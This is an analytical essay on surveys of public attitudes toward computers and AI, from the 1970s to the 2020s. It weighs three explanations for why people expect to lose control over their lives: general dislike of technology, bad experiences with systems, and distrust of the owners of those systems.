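In 1971, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an association of computing bodies, and *Time* magazine surveyed the American public about computers. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) compared some of the results with those of a 1975 survey by the magazine *Creative Computing*, which received replies from 843 people in the United States and Germany. About a third of them had training or experience in computing, and 36% were students or people aged 20 and under.

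In 1975, 92% of the adults surveyed said that a person could not escape the influence of computers, a share that Creative Computing (1976) describes as almost unchanged since the AFIPS and *Time* survey. That year, 82% also thought computers would improve law enforcement, and 79% thought they would improve health care. At least 74% (92 plus 82, minus 100) must therefore have thought both that computers were inescapable and that they would improve law enforcement. For most people who thought computers were inescapable, that belief can't have come from a general dislike of them.

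However, being unable to escape an influence doesn't necessarily mean losing control. Nobody in 1975 could escape the influence of electricity, for example. The question has the same weakness as the one about AI's influence that experts answered in 2026.

Among the adults surveyed, 50% disagreed that computers dehumanize society and 37% agreed, according to Creative Computing. Ahl found that respondents on the whole did not feel particularly threatened by computers, though young people felt more threatened than adults.

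Credit rating is the use of computers in the 1971 survey that comes closest to an algorithmic decision. Three quarters of Americans approved of using computers to store and check credit ratings in 1971, compared with 64% of respondents to a second survey in 1975. Ahl called this a substantial decline and noted that people had become more optimistic about most other uses. If so, opinion on credit moved in the opposite direction from opinion on computers in general. But the second survey included German respondents, many students and an unusual number of people who knew about computing, so the decline may only reflect who answered.

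Two other reports from the period describe the same mix of approval and worry. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short article in a computing magazine, summarises a national survey, probably the one by AFIPS and *Time*, and its title gives the result. In a Louis Harris poll, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*, 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, and 80% thought they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. So at least 40% approved of computers while worrying about what other people would do with them.

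### Attitude, skill and familiarity in recent surveys

Researchers usually measure a general attitude with a scale, which averages the answers to several questions to reduce noise. In 2022, Baumann and colleagues gave their Swiss respondents three such scales. The first used nine questions to measure affinity for technology, or how much people like to engage with it. The second measured digital skills by asking how familiar people were with terms such as "phishing" and "cache". On the third, respondents rated their understanding of AI terms such as "neural networks".

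The correlations among the three scales ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. Baumann and colleagues considered them strong enough to keep only the digital skills scale for the 2023 survey. This is a common way to shorten a questionnaire, but squaring these rank correlations shows that any two scales shared only 20% to 31% of the variance in people's rankings, so digital skills are only a rough guide to answers on the other two scales. For example, a network engineer may know what a cache is but refuse to have a smart speaker at home.

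Acceptance of AI decisions fell between the two Swiss surveys. Because the 2023 survey dropped the scale measuring affinity for technology, the data don't show whether people had become less positive about technology in general or only about AI making decisions.

Differences between groups offer some indirect evidence. Araujo and colleagues (2020), cited by Baumann and colleagues, found that people with more education and familiarity with AI tended to accept AI more and trust its decisions more. They also compared how risky, useful and fair women and men considered automated decisions, and found that the differences varied by field. If a general dislike of technology explained why women are more sceptical, the gap should be about the same in every field. But the gap also varied in the Swiss data, where in 2023 it was twice as large for AI diagnosis as for stopping a patient's therapy. Both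 sexes rated stopping therapy near the bottom of the scale, which left less room for a gap and could explain some of the difference.

Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked a representative German sample about the risks and benefits of using AI for 71 tasks. Kieslich and colleagues report that Germans saw "deciding on legal cases" as one of the tasks with high risk and limited benefit, and that the balance of risk and benefit depended on the context.

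Ratings like these can show whether people see more risk in some tasks than in others, and whether some people see more risk in everything. If all Germans rated the risk of AI judges at 90 out of 100 and the risk of AI translators at 20, a general attitude could not explain any of the variation, because everyone would have given the same answers. If half the population rated both tasks at 90 and the other half rated both at 20, general attitude would explain all of it. Germans judged legal decisions more harshly than many other tasks, so a general attitude can't fully explain their answers, but it may still explain much of why one German's ratings are higher than another's.

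Kieslich and colleagues point out that risk ratings in surveys of this kind also don't show what people are afraid of. Someone who rates an AI judge as risky may expect wrongful convictions, bias or a lack of empathy. Two people could give the same rating even if one would accept software controlling the outcome as long as it were accurate and fair, and the other would object however well it performed.

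Studies reviewed by Kieslich and colleagues have found that people who see more risk in AI are more hesitant to use it and more in favor of strong regulation. Another found that people who know more about AI tend to "underestimate" its risks, but nobody knows the right level of risk for many of the outcomes in these surveys. It is safer to conclude that people who know more see less risk. This could be because they understand AI better, or because people who like AI are more likely to learn about it.

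### Three explanations for the same answers

If a survey finds that people who dislike technology are more likely to expect a loss of control, there are at least three plausible reasons. Their general attitude may shape the expectation. Experience with particular systems may shape both the attitude and the expectation. Or people may distrust the companies and governments that own the systems, and expect to lose control to them while still liking the technology.

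The forecast of lost control is more than an expression of dislike for technology, so the first explanation is wrong in its strongest form. Most adults in 1975 thought computers both inescapable and useful, and in the library survey feeling powerless was almost unrelated to expecting a worse life. Likewise, most of the AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024 wanted more control over AI, though few were mainly concerned about it. A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible. People who predicted that the individual would no longer count were clearly less likely to expect computers to improve life, and some of them may well have based that prediction on their general impression of computers. The reverse is just as possible, because people who expect to count for nothing have a good reason to dislike what they think will cause it.

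*Experience.* *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, a chapter of a 1973 report by a US government advisory committee, describes how the second explanation might work. It argues that customers at the mercy of a computerized billing system come to resent other uses of computers too. The committee gave no survey data for this, but it did give examples of frustrating systems. One was the National Driver Register, which let American states check whether another state had withdrawn an applicant's driving licence. Its operators found about 500 probable matches a day and estimated that three quarters were correct. That left about 125 people a day who might have to prove that they had not lost their licences, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on them.

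One of those 125 could easily come away disliking computers and expecting little control over the next decision a computer made about her, without either opinion causing the other. If bad experiences correlated at 0.5 with disliking computers and at 0.5 with expecting less control, the two opinions would correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) even with no direct link between them. Researchers could check for a direct link by comparing people whose experiences were equally bad. If there is no direct link, the correlation should disappear among these people.

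Ahl's survey contains a small piece of evidence for this account. Young people were less optimistic than adults about most uses of computers, but fewer of them objected to computerized credit ratings (8%, compared with 13% of adults). If general attitude were decisive, more of them should have objected. Ahl suggested that adults objected more because they had run into problems with credit records that most young people had not yet experienced. The difference is only just larger than the margin of error for random samples of that size, and these samples weren't random.

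Experience with a technology doesn't always move people's opinions of it and their expectations of control in the same direction. In the study by Araujo and colleagues, people more familiar with AI were more accepting of it, whereas the Americans who knew most about how marketers use data were the most likely to be resigned to having little control over it. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but someone who works in online advertising could easily admire the software and still not expect to be able to avoid it.

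Distrust of owners is the explanation that fits the experts' argument about what companies gain by keeping control to themselves. It also fits the library survey fairly well. Respondents rejected the idea that computers have minds of their own but agreed that people could use them for evil purposes. By the same approximation as before, the second belief correlated at only −0.10 with expecting a better life, so respondents could worry about who had computers and still like them. This is only indirect evidence about owners, though, because the phrase "the wrong hands" suggests criminals more than banks or ministries.

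*Latent Effects* took a similar view of the danger. The committee saw no evidence that a computer could take over anything its programmers had not told it to. It was more concerned about employees who took bribes for personal data or passed it to outsiders as a favor, and about specialists who treated questions of social policy as matters of technical efficiency. Much of what experts told Pew more than 40 years later was similar to this last concern.

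This explanation is hard to test because technology can also cause the distrust. The committee thought that fear of abuse in large government databases could badly damage people's confidence in government. If a survey found that distrustful people expect less control, that expectation could have caused the distrust in at least some of them. Distrust also overlaps with experience, because many people who distrust their bank do so because of something it did.

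The existing surveys are therefore enough to reject the strong version of the first explanation, but not to separate the other two. Kieslich and colleagues came closest to asking the right questions. They asked Germans about their own use of AI, their experience of discrimination, and how fair they think AI and, separately, the legal system are, so their data can distinguish someone who distrusts software from someone who distrusts courts. But the researchers used the answers to explain whether people accept the risks of legal AI, and a person can accept a risk without having any view on who will control such decisions in 2035.

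Interviewing the same people twice would help more than adding questions, because software would refuse some borrowers a loan between the two interviews. If experience drives opinions of both technology and control, these borrowers should come to like technology less and expect less control. If distrust of the software's owner matters instead, they should expect less control and think worse of the bank, but like other technology, such as their phones, as much as before.
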